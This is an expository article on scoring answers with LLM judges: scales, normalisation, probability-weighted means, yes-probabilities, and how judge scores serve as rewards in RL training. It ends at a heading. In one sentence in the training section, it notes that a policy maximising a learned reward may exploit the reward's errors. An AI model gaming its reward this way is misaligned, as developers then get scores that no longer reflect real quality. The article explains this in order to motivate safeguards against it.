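# Scoring answers with a language model on a fixed scale, and how those scores relate to implicit rewards

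## What a judge score and a reward are

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates answers, usually ones written by another language model. It often gives a judge score, which is a number in a fixed range. Developers use these scores to measure how good a model is and, increasingly, to train one. In training, the score serves as the reward, the number that training tries to increase. Measurement and training have different requirements, so a score can be a poor measure of quality but a good reward, or the reverse.

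If an LLM judge scores four answers to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, at 95, 90, 90 and 60 out of 100, then A is apparently the best and D the worst. It is less clear what a 90 means beyond being lower than a 95, whether a 90 on another prompt would mark an equally good answer, and whether a developer could get better answers by training a model to raise such scores.

### Judges and reward models

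A judge can be an ordinary chat model with a short prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a typical one. The prompt describes the model as an expert evaluator, lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as criteria, and ends with an instruction to return a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. It doesn't define the difference between a 90 and an 85, so any scale the scores follow must come from the judge's training.

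Grading one answer at a time like this is pointwise scoring. The alternative is pairwise comparison, where the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a well-known pairwise prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, in which the judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict for assistant A, assistant B, or a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) connects pairwise judging with collecting preferences for training, and pointwise scoring with work that needs an absolute judgement, such as marking a student's solution against a rubric. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a comparison can put one answer above another but can't show that both are bad.

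An explicit reward model also turns a prompt and an answer into a number. It is a language model with a small added output layer that maps the model's final internal state to one real number. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with an LLM judge, which writes its score as text, typically an integer, so several answers can easily get the same score (as B and C do here).

An explicit reward model is usually trained on pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that answer *i* beats answer *j* is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two rewards and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 501 and 500. As Lambert notes, the probability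 depends only on the difference, so the data can't determine the level of the rewards. The reward is therefore unnormalised. It has no fixed range, and its level for a given prompt is meaningless, whereas a judge's score of 90 at least appears to have a meaningful level.

### Training against a reward

The language model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes some answers, a judge or reward model gives each one a number, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable.

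Left to itself this loop tends to go wrong. A learned reward has errors in it, and a policy that maximises the reward and nothing else may exploit those errors, which is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a penalty. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, a fixed model that is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Lightly simplified from Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the objective is

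$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbols are:

- $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference policy.
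- $r(x,y)$ is the reward.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, the outer one over prompts and the inner one over answers that the policy itself writes.
- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy would rarely write.
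- $\beta$ is the price of that divergence. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward.

Lamparth and colleagues state the exact solution to this objective. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by the sum of these products over all answers.

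For example, suppose the four answers are the only possible ones, the reference policy gives each a 25% chance, the rewards are the judge scores divided by 100, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy then writes A 45% of the time, B and C 27% each, and D about 1%.

### Order, differences and level

A score like 90 can be meaningful in three separate ways. Its order relative to other scores can show which answers are better. Differences between scores can show how much better, so that a drop from 90 to 60 is six times as serious as a drop from 95 to 90. And its level can mark a certain quality, even without another answer to compare it with.

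Training with the objective above doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If the judge scored every answer 50 points lower, giving 45, 40, 40 and 10, the best policy would be the same, because every policy's average reward would fall by the same amount. The shift can also differ between prompts. A judge could score poems leniently and proofs harshly without changing the best policy, as long as the scores for all answers to the same prompt shift by the same amount.

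Changing the differences between scores changes the best policy, even if the order stays the same. If the scores become 95, 65, 65 and 60, the best policy writes A 89% of the time, B and C 4% each, and D 3%. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair of answers and still produce different policies. They also note that multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Using raw scores out of 100 and leaving $\beta$ at 0.1 therefore gives a policy that writes A practically every time. To recover the earlier result, $\beta$ would have to be 10.

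The gaps also affect how fast training goes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for answers the policy is likely to write. They proved that when this variance is low, the objective is nearly flat and the policy improves slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. If a second judge gave our four answers 95, 94, 94 and 93, the order would stay the same, but the variance would be about 380 times smaller, assuming the four answers are equally likely. The minimum training time in their theorem scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it would be roughly seven times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training doesn't have, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory.

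So training uses the differences between scores whether or not they mean anything, which is a bit worrying because there is little reason to assume that a judge's points are evenly spaced. *Accounting for Bias* recommends treating scores as ordered categories with unequal steps, and warns that treating them as evenly spaced can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, an error that more data won't fix. The warning is about leaderboards, but it applies at least as much to an objective with $e^{r/\beta}$ in its solution.

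Picking the best of several answers to one prompt requires only that the scores put them in the right order. Averaging scores over many prompts, or counting how many answers are good enough to use, also requires the scores to be at the right level. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example in which someone who has done paralegal work rates five AI-drafted case summaries on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or above is good enough to use. The worker gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge's order matches the worker's exactly, but three summaries are usable by the worker's ratings and none are by the judge's.

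They then measured this problem in real judges, using 4,501 ratings that workers had given to AI answers on tasks from their own occupations. All 33 judge set-ups ordered pairs of answers better than chance, but the share of answers they scored as acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, against 61.1% for the workers. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average, but still overstated the acceptable share by 17.3 percentage points because its scores clustered near the threshold. Even the best judge with near-complete coverage ordered pairs only slightly better than a simple word-frequency model trained on the workers' ratings (0.658 against 0.643, where chance is 0.5).

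A score of 90 on one prompt may not mean the same thing as a 90 on another. Lyu and Thompson show that one can stretch and shift the scores within each task to give that task any average without changing any ranking inside it. In practice, they found more than 7,000 pairs of tasks where a judge reproduced the workers' ordering within both tasks, but the judge's average was higher on one task and the workers' average was higher on the other.

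A score's level also depends on which judge gave it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The judges differed in average severity by as much as 219 points, even though their correlations with human marks were similar (0.47 to 0.56). Changing the model version shifted scores by up to 133 points. Calibrating a judge on a sample of human-marked essays removed most of the offset, but not the disagreements about particular essays. A score of 90 out of 100 is therefore incomplete without the judge's name and version.

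A rank correlation can't detect any of this, because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) therefore argues for reporting the size of the errors alongside the rank agreement. However, a judge can have a low average error and still fail to tell good work from poor. For example, if a judge gave every answer a score close to the class average, its scores would look reasonable but be useless as a reward, because training needs differences between scores.

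### Three meanings of "normalised"

Papers on judges and rewards use the word "normalised" for at least three different operations, which are easy to confuse. Here is what each does to the four answers.

| Answer | Judge score | Rescaled to 0–1 | Standardised within the group | Probability under the best policy ($\beta$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 45% |
| B | 90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 27% |
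| C | 90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 27% |
| D | 60 | 0.60 | −1.71 | 1% |

A rescaled score is the judge score minus the bottom of the range, divided by the width of the range. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) uses "normalized" in this sense, to compare scores from scales with different endpoints. Rescaling changes only the unit, so if the level of a 90 on a 0–100 scale is meaningful, the level of the rescaled 0.90 is too.

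A standardised score is the judge score minus the mean of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mean here is 83.75 and the standard deviation is about 13.9. Standardising removes both the level of the scores and the size of the gaps between them. Scores of 45, 40, 40 and 10 would give the same column. The second judge's 95, 94, 94 and 93 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a spread of two points becomes about as large as a spread of thirty-five.

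The last column comes from dividing by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses such a constant to obtain the best policy, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) calls it the partition function, $Z(x)$. The constant is specific to this prompt and is about 7,500 for the four answers. If every score dropped by 50 points, it would fall to about 50 and the percentages would stay the same. The division normalises the policy, while the rewards can have any range.

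Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model gives each answer what *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls an implicit reward. This number depends on how much more or less probable the answer is under the trained model than under the reference policy.

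## How to get a score from a judge

Unlike an implicit reward, a judge score requires a prompt that tells the judge what to grade and on what scale. It also requires a method for turning the judge's output into a number, and the choice of method can change the judge's accuracy by several percentage points.

### Writing the prompt

A judge prompt starts with the task and the criteria. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) showed the judge a news article and a summary of it, defined a quality such as coherence, and asked for a rating of that quality alone. They also had the model expand the definition into a list of steps (read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score) and added the list to the prompt. Prompts for judging chat answers tend to be broader. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a prompt that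 lists seven factors, from helpfulness to ethicality, and asks for a single score without weighting the factors. *CALM* (2026), which grades written reasoning on maths problems, asks for separate scores for completeness, coherence, conciseness and justification. Its prompt also tells the judge not to solve the problem independently, because the aim is to grade the derivation and not just the final answer.

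The prompt then states the range. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a software package for detecting false statements by language models, offers four ranges: correct or incorrect; correct, uncertain or incorrect; a five-point scale; and any value from 0 to 1. The choice of range affects the scores, so it is worth testing.

Descriptions of particular scores help clarify what the numbers mean. Yasunaga and colleagues defined every score from 0 ("unusable") to 10 ("outstanding"), then fine-tuned the judge on 4,000 answers that people had rated by those definitions. Writing 101 definitions for a 0–100 scale is impractical, but a prompt can describe the low end, the middle and the high end. A scored example can also clarify the scale. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the judge first scores an answer to a different question of the same kind. That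 answer and its score then go into the prompt for each of the four answers to be graded.

If a good answer is already known, the prompt can include it as a reference. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses a prompt that defines its whole scale by how well an answer matches the reference, from 0 for unrelated to 4 for a complete match. The judge then doesn't have to work out the right answer, but it may give a lower score to a good answer that differs from the reference.

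Finally, the prompt can ask for some reasoning before the number, and it should fix the format of the number. Here is a short prompt with all of these parts:

```
Grade how well the answer below responds to the question.
Consider whether it is correct, complete and clear. Do not
reward length for its own sake.

Give a whole number from 0 to 100, where
  0 = wrong, off-topic or harmful
 50 = partly right, with a fault the reader would have to fix
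100 = correct and complete, with nothing to fix

Question: {question}
Reference answer, if there is one: {reference}
Answer to grade: {answer}

First describe the answer's main strength and main fault in
two sentences. Then, on a new line, write "Score:" followed
by the number and nothing else.
```

The exact wording of the judge's prompt may have little effect on the order of the scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, grade solutions to research-level maths problems with three different prompts. The prompts shifted the scale of the scores, but the rankings from any two prompts had a correlation above 0.9. Changing the prompt therefore matters mostly for uses that depend on more than the order, such as a fixed pass mark.

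### Reading the number

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Score:", most of that probability should be on numbers. We keep only the probabilities of the allowed scores and divide each by their sum to get the judgement distribution.

The usual way to read it is to take the most likely score, also called the mode. This is what a judge writes at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1 the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which gives a sampled score. A developer can also draw several samples and average them, or skip the sampling and compute the average that it would converge to. This is the probability-weighted mean,

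$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s} s\,p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$ in the judgement distribution.

Suppose a judge grades two answers, E and F, and puts all of its probability on three scores.

| Answer | Probability of 80 | Probability of 85 | Probability of 90 | Most likely score | Probability-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 85 | 85.5 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85 | 83.5 |

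The answers tie on their most likely score, although the judge's score distributions clearly favour E. With one sampled score per answer, E is ahead 47% of the time, the answers tie 36% and F is ahead 17%. Averaging 20 samples per answer cuts the chance of the wrong order to about 2%. The weighted mean always puts E ahead by 2 points and needs only one call per answer.

The weighted mean comes from *G-Eval*. Liu, Iter and colleagues noticed that one digit often dominated the scores, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that judges wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Both problems leave many answers with the same score. Weighting helped modestly on a set of news summaries with human ratings. It raised the average rank correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones from 0.35 to 0.40, and GPT-4's from 0.50 to 0.51. On a different rank correlation, Kendall's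 tau, GPT-4 did worse with weighting (0.42 against 0.45). They attribute this to tau counting a tie neither for nor against the judge, so a judge that often gives tied scores isn't penalized for getting close comparisons wrong.

### When the probabilities are hard to get

The formula is simple, but it needs a probability for every score, and that is often awkward to get.

Some models have a single token for every whole number up to 100. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relies on this when it uses GPT-4o to grade answers from 0 to 100 and sums the numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. Other models write one digit at a time, so the probability of 85 is the probability of an 8 times the probability of a 5 after it. A single run gives the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit the judge wrote. If the judge writes an 8 for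 both E and F, the calculation leaves out the chance of a 90, and the means become 83.6 and 82.8. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8 because much of E's advantage was its larger chance of a 90.

The easiest solution is to use a single-digit range, such as the 1 to 9 that Wang and colleagues used in their main experiments. Developers who run the judge on their own machines can instead compute a probability for each complete score. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) does this for every allowed score, on ranges up to 1–100.

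The code also has to find the score in the output. Wang and colleagues look for the format that the prompt specified. If it specified none, they take the last position where valid scores have more than half of the probability. If that fails too, they record the minimum score of 1. This is a reasonable default for a benchmark. In training, however, it would penalize a good answer for the judge's formatting mistake, so calling the judge again or dropping the answer would be safer.

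Bouchard and colleagues point out that some interfaces don't expose token probabilities, whereas a score written as text works with any chat model. Other interfaces expose only part of the distribution. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial interface that returns only the 20 most probable tokens, which can't cover 101 possible scores. The loss is probably small when most of the probability is on a few round numbers.

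When a judge's token probabilities aren't available, they can be estimated by sampling. GPT-4 didn't provide them in 2023, so Liu, Iter and colleagues ran it 20 times per summary at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each score as an estimate of its probability. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* used the same method two years later. At lower temperatures the samples concentrate on the most likely score, and at 0 all 20 would be practically identical. Sampling also takes more compute, which is why Yasunaga and colleagues preferred token probabilities.

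### Mean against mode

Wang and colleagues compared taking the mean of a judge's output distribution with taking its mode. Their four judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one of which (Prometheus 2) was built for evaluation. The test data were pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a human label for the better one. 2,985 pairs came from RewardBench, and 1,132 came from MT-Bench, where they used only pairs on which the human annotators all agreed. A judge got one point for the right order, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong order. The judges scored answers one at a time, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one, each with and without a short explanation first. The mean scored higher than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, method and type of question.

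These are the overall RewardBench accuracies, in per cent, for pointwise scoring:

| Judge | Mode, no explanation | Mean, no explanation | Mode, after explanation | Mean, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Nearly all of the difference between the mean and the mode (the most likely score) comes from ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs. On those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time, while the mode's ties count as 50%. This adds about 4 points of accuracy (0.17 × 22), which is the whole gap in the table. On the other 83% of pairs, the mean and the mode were almost equally accurate. So the mean helps by recovering slight preferences that the mode rounds away, not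 by judging clear cases better.

Yasunaga and colleagues report a larger gain. Replacing whole-number scores with the weighted mean raised their fine-tuned judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 66.9% to 84.6%. Some of this gain may come from how they count ties. On the hardest chat questions, the whole-number scores reached only 35.7% accuracy, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that ties counted as errors.

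A finer scale might also reduce ties, since it leaves more room between answers. Wang and colleagues compared 99 levels with 9 and found that the effect depended on the judge and on whether they used the mean, median or mode. With GPT-4o, the tie rate fell from 16% to 3% for the mean rounded to the nearest whole score, and from 17% to 9% for the median. For the mode, it rose from 17% to 20%, and accuracy dropped by 2.3 points. With Llama, the mode's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy barely changed.

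A likely reason is that judges favour round numbers. On the 99-level scale, after an explanation, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036, and each number adjacent to a multiple of 5 only 0.002. The 19 multiples of 5 together had about two-thirds of the probability. So a judge asked for a number from 1 to 99 mostly chooses among far fewer options, and the mode doesn't show whether the option above it or the one below was more probable.

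Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse score that uses the whole distribution. It starts with the mean and subtracts a penalty based on how far the scores below the mean fall short of it. For E and F it gives 83.0 and 81.3. On RewardBench it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%, gains that hardly justify the extra code. The distribution also tended to be wider where human annotators disagreed, but the correlations were weak (0.14 to 0.24 for pointwise scoring).

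Liu, James and colleagues compared the mean and mode for six more recent judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the newest being Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and translation. The mean again agreed better with human ratings in most of the runs where they could compare the two. They also combined judges by merging their distributions before taking a mean, using a small trained model to set the weights for each answer. This raised the average rank correlation with human ratings to 0.383, from 0.304 when all judges had equal weight. The best single judge for each task reached 0.341, but the difference between 0.341 and 0.383 was too uncertain to count as an improvement.

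### Reasoning before the score

When the mean is used as the score, judges seem to be more accurate if they don't explain themselves first, even though reasoning helps language models with many other tasks. In the table above, all four judges were more accurate without an explanation, Prometheus by more than 10 points. Across all the tests in which a judge gave scores, dropping the explanation improved the mean's accuracy in 30 of 40 cases.

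Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of spread. On the 1–9 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's judgement distribution on RewardBench averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Once the judge has written that an answer contains a serious error, it puts almost all the probability on low scores, even if the distribution would have been wide without the explanation. The mean then adds little information beyond the mode.

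In symbols, let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ an explanation that the judge might write. The full judgement distribution is an average over explanations:

$$p(s\mid x,y)=\sum_{z} p(z\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x,y,z).$$

Reading the probabilities after one explanation gives $p(s\mid x,y,z)$ for that explanation only. Suppose half of the explanations a judge might write mention a calculation error and lead to a 60, while the other half don't mention it and lead to a 90. The mean over all explanations is 75, but each run puts most of the probability on either 60 or 90. Estimating the full mean requires generating many explanations and averaging their scores. Yasunaga and colleagues decided against this because of the extra computation, and because scoring directly had worked about as well as reasoning first in their fine-tuned judge.

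The "chain of thought" in *G-Eval* is the list of evaluation steps in the prompt, which is the same for every summary. Adding this list raised GPT-4's average correlation from 0.50 to 0.51, and the paper is sometimes cited as evidence for reasoning. But the list contains no assessment of any particular answer, so it shouldn't narrow the distribution of scores the way reasoning about that answer does.

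Reasoning did help smaller judges when they picked the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues also tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and didn't average over several explanations, so their result is evidence only against using one short explanation.

The result also comes from older models. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and such a judge might gain more from catching errors than it loses from having less spread in its scores. There is little direct evidence on whether the mean or the mode works better for these judges, and practice varies. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averages 64 separate calls for each solution. Each call samples a new explanation as well as a score, so the average estimates the mean over both. *CALM* makes a single call to a much larger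 judge, Qwen3.5-397B, at temperature 0. The judge writes a one-sentence rationale and then scores in steps of 10. This discards nearly all of the distribution, but that does less harm when the aim is to compare averages over many problems. For choosing between two answers to the same question, averaging several calls is safer if the budget allows it.

### The probability of "yes"

A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a solution is correct. The probability of "yes" then serves as a score between 0 and 1:

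$$s=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}.$$

The probability of "yes" is the weighted mean for a scale with only two scores, 1 for yes and 0 for no. This avoids scores with several digits, but models usually have several tokens for each word, such as with and without a capital letter. *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, then divides the total for yes by the total for both words. The argument for using the probability instead of the written verdict is the same as for the mean, that a plain yes or no produces many ties and loses most of the information about which answer is better.

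A yes-probability shows how strongly the judge favours "yes", rather than how good the answer is, which a 0–100 score is meant to measure. An elegant proof and a clumsy but correct one could therefore both get 0.99. A yes-probability is also an unreliable estimate of the chance that the answer is right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* checked token probabilities on a related task, in which a judge picked the better of two answers, A and B, for 490 pairs. Most of the probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. Where they implied on average a 3% chance that A was better, A won 31% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability in its answer reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12.

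Poor calibration matters less if the scores are only used to rank answers. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the yes-probability this way. In one of its examples, the judge checks two Python functions for computing Fibonacci numbers. The correct one gets 0.67. The other has an extra line that makes the second number 2 instead of 1, and it gets 0.35.

They tested the method on RewardBench against a judge that gives a score from 1 to 5. The yes-probability was much more accurate for all eight small models, with 77.7% against 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78.1% against 17.4% for Mistral-7B. Guessing would give 50%, and Mistral's 17.4% is probably so far below that mainly because of ties again. Their accuracy measure requires the better answer to score strictly higher, and they report that the 1–5 judge often gave both answers the same score. The comparison is therefore good evidence that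 the yes-probability separates answers that whole-number scores don't, but weaker evidence that its judgments are better. A fairer comparison is with a judge that picks between the two answers directly. With GPT-4o mini, the yes-probability was slightly more accurate than that judge on average (82.6% against 80.9%) but much less accurate on maths (59.5% against 73.4%).

These accuracies may also overstate how well the models judge. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, got 88% on RewardBench's maths pairs. It got 48%, no better than guessing, on the maths pairs in RM-Bench, which was built to test whether a judge notices subtle errors and resists being swayed by style. It seems unlikely that the model was checking the maths on RewardBench. Garg and colleagues also chose their prompts by trying them on samples from RewardBench, which may have raised their accuracies a little.

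For training, the policy wrote four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and graded them itself. The answer with the highest yes-probability became the preferred one in a pair, the answer with the lowest became the rejected one, and DPO trained the policy on the pairs. IPO stands for "implicit preference optimization", a confusing name here because the method doesn't use DPO's implicit reward to choose the pairs.

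Training on pairs chosen by the yes-probability raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's average over five benchmarks from 50.8 to 54.4. (The paper prints 53.5 for the starting model, but its five results average 50.8.) More than half of the gain came from AlpacaEval, where another language model compares the answers with those of an older model. Pairs chosen by an explicit reward model gave 53.1, and pairs chosen by 1–5 scores gave 48.0, worse than no training. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the explicit reward model did better than the yes-probability, with 14.9 against 13.2. Each result comes from a single training run and 500 questions per benchmark, so the small differences between the yes-probability and the reward model could easily be noise. The gap between the yes-probability and the 1–5 scores is less likely to be noise, particularly as it appeared with both models.

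## Choosing the range and rescaling it

A judge prompt has to state a range, and developers often pick 0–5, 0–10 or 0–100 out of habit. The choice is harmless if the judge has one underlying opinion of an answer and only expresses it in different units, the way a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In that case the scores from any two ranges should agree after rescaling:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

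where $s$ is the judge score and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the ends of the range. A judge that gives our answers A, B, C and D 95, 90, 90 and 60 on a 0–100 scale would then give them 4.75, 4.5, 4.5 and 3 on 0–5. On a strange scale from 6.2 to 7.2 it would give 7.15, 7.1, 7.1 and 6.8. All three sets rescale to 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60.

If the range changes how the judge uses the numbers, however, the rescaled scores will differ, and nothing in the formula will reveal it.

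### The same answers on thirteen ranges

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested the assumption by changing only the range. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then scored its own answers on thirteen ranges. The prompt asked for a single number for correctness, completeness and quality, and didn't describe what any score meant. Six ranges were ordinary and started at 0, from 0–1 up to 0–1000. Most of the others were deliberately awkward, such as −5 to 2, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.74 to 1.48. The rescaled scores are multiplied by 100 here, so one point is a hundredth of the range.

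These are the results for 0–100 against 0–5, including two open-ended benchmarks (WildBench and WritingBench) that they added later:

| Benchmark | Task | Mean on 0–5 | Mean on 0–100 | Answers that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Maths | 86.5 | 87.8 | 5.0% |
| AIME | Competition maths | 70.7 | 71.0 | 9.2% |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 77.5 | 78.0 | 7.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 85.1 | 84.1 | 5.7% |
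| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat prompts | 97.4 | 93.3 | 6.6% |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83.2 | 82.5 | 24.2% |
| WildBench | Real user requests | 85.3 | 83.4 | 17.2% |
| WritingBench | Writing | 89.9 | 85.9 | 14.1% |

On IFEval the mean score fell by only 0.7 points because increases and decreases mostly cancelled out, but almost a quarter of the answers moved by more than 10 points. Rounding can't explain these moves. If the judge rounded the same underlying score to the nearest whole number on each range, no answer could move by more than 10 points between 0–5 and 0–100.

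Across the twelve alternatives to the 0–5 range, 14.2% of the scores on the six original benchmarks moved by more than 10 points, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. The 14.2% includes ranges nobody would choose in practice. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points, calculated from the paper's counts, was 9.6% for 0–10, 10.7% for 0–100 and 24.0% for 0.74–1.48.

Some of that movement is probably noise. Kim and colleagues didn't run the judge twice on the same range, so there is no baseline to subtract. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from largely the same group, includes repeat runs. With an unchanged prompt at temperature 0, GPT-5-mini gave the same score 73% to 83% of the time on four benchmarks with a 1–5 scale, and 64% of the time on one with a 1–10 scale. One step on a 1–5 scale is worth 25 points, so repetition alone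 moved between a sixth and a quarter of the 1–5 scores by more than 10 points. The judge in that paper had to write out its reasoning and then give a whole number, both of which may make it less repeatable, so the rates don't carry over directly.

Noise could still account for much of the 10.7%. It explains the 4-point drop in the Arena-Hard average less well, since random changes should roughly cancel over 500 answers. It also doesn't explain why the 0.74–1.48 range changed more than twice as many scores as the 0–100 range did.

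The range mattered more for open-ended tasks. Averaged over the twelve alternatives, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the last four benchmarks in the table, against 11.8% on the first four, whose answers can be checked. For 0–100 alone, the figures are 15.5% and 6.9%. A judge that finds a wrong final answer can put it near the bottom of any range, but a decent essay with a dull ending has no obvious score. The prompt also included a reference answer where one existed, which may have made scores on the checkable tasks more consistent. But Arena-Hard, which is open-ended, had a lower rate than AIME (9.9% against 14.6%), perhaps because nearly all of its answers already received top marks.

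### Preferred numbers and the top of the range

On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave a 5, which rescales to 100, in 78.9% of its evaluations. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of evaluations. Since (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8, its usual score for a good answer rescaled to 80 instead of 100. A judge whose opinion of the answers didn't depend on the scale would have given 7.2 about as often as it gave 5 on the 0–5 scale.

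This made the 6.2–7.2 scale by far the worst that Kim and colleagues tried. On average over the six benchmarks, 81.5% of its scores, after rescaling, differed by more than 10 points from the same answers' scores on the 0–100 scale. On a 6–7 scale, which is just as wide, only 16.0% did. So the large differences came from where the top of the range fell relative to a number the judge tends to write. On a 3.7–4.7 scale, the most common score was 4.6, which rescales to 90, and 59.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

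A strange boundary isn't always harmful. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge's most common score was the maximum, 2.04. Many other scores landed on 2.0, but that rescales to 95, close enough to the top to do little harm. It is unclear why the most common score was the maximum when the maximum was 2.04 but not when it was 7.2. In the experiments on boundaries, the most common score was below the maximum only when the maximum was 4.7 or 7.2, and not when it had two decimal places, such as 2.85 or 4.07. With so few ranges, this may be a coincidence.

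Width also had an effect, but a smaller one. Widening the range from 0.74–1.48 to 0.74–15.74 cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 16.0% to 9.6%. This makes sense because rounding to the nearest tenth can shift a score by up to 7 points on the narrow scale but by almost nothing on the wide one.

On ordinary ranges, judges tend to give scores that are multiples of 5, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found the same in 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to summaries. *CBEval* (2024) also reports it in the grades of 1,000 student essays, where 65 was the most common. Rounding to a multiple of 5 shifts a score on 0–100 by only 2 or 3 points, so the main problem is that it creates ties. Defaulting to 65 when uncertain is more serious, because the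 judge can then give very different essays the same grade.

### Telling the judge when to use the maximum

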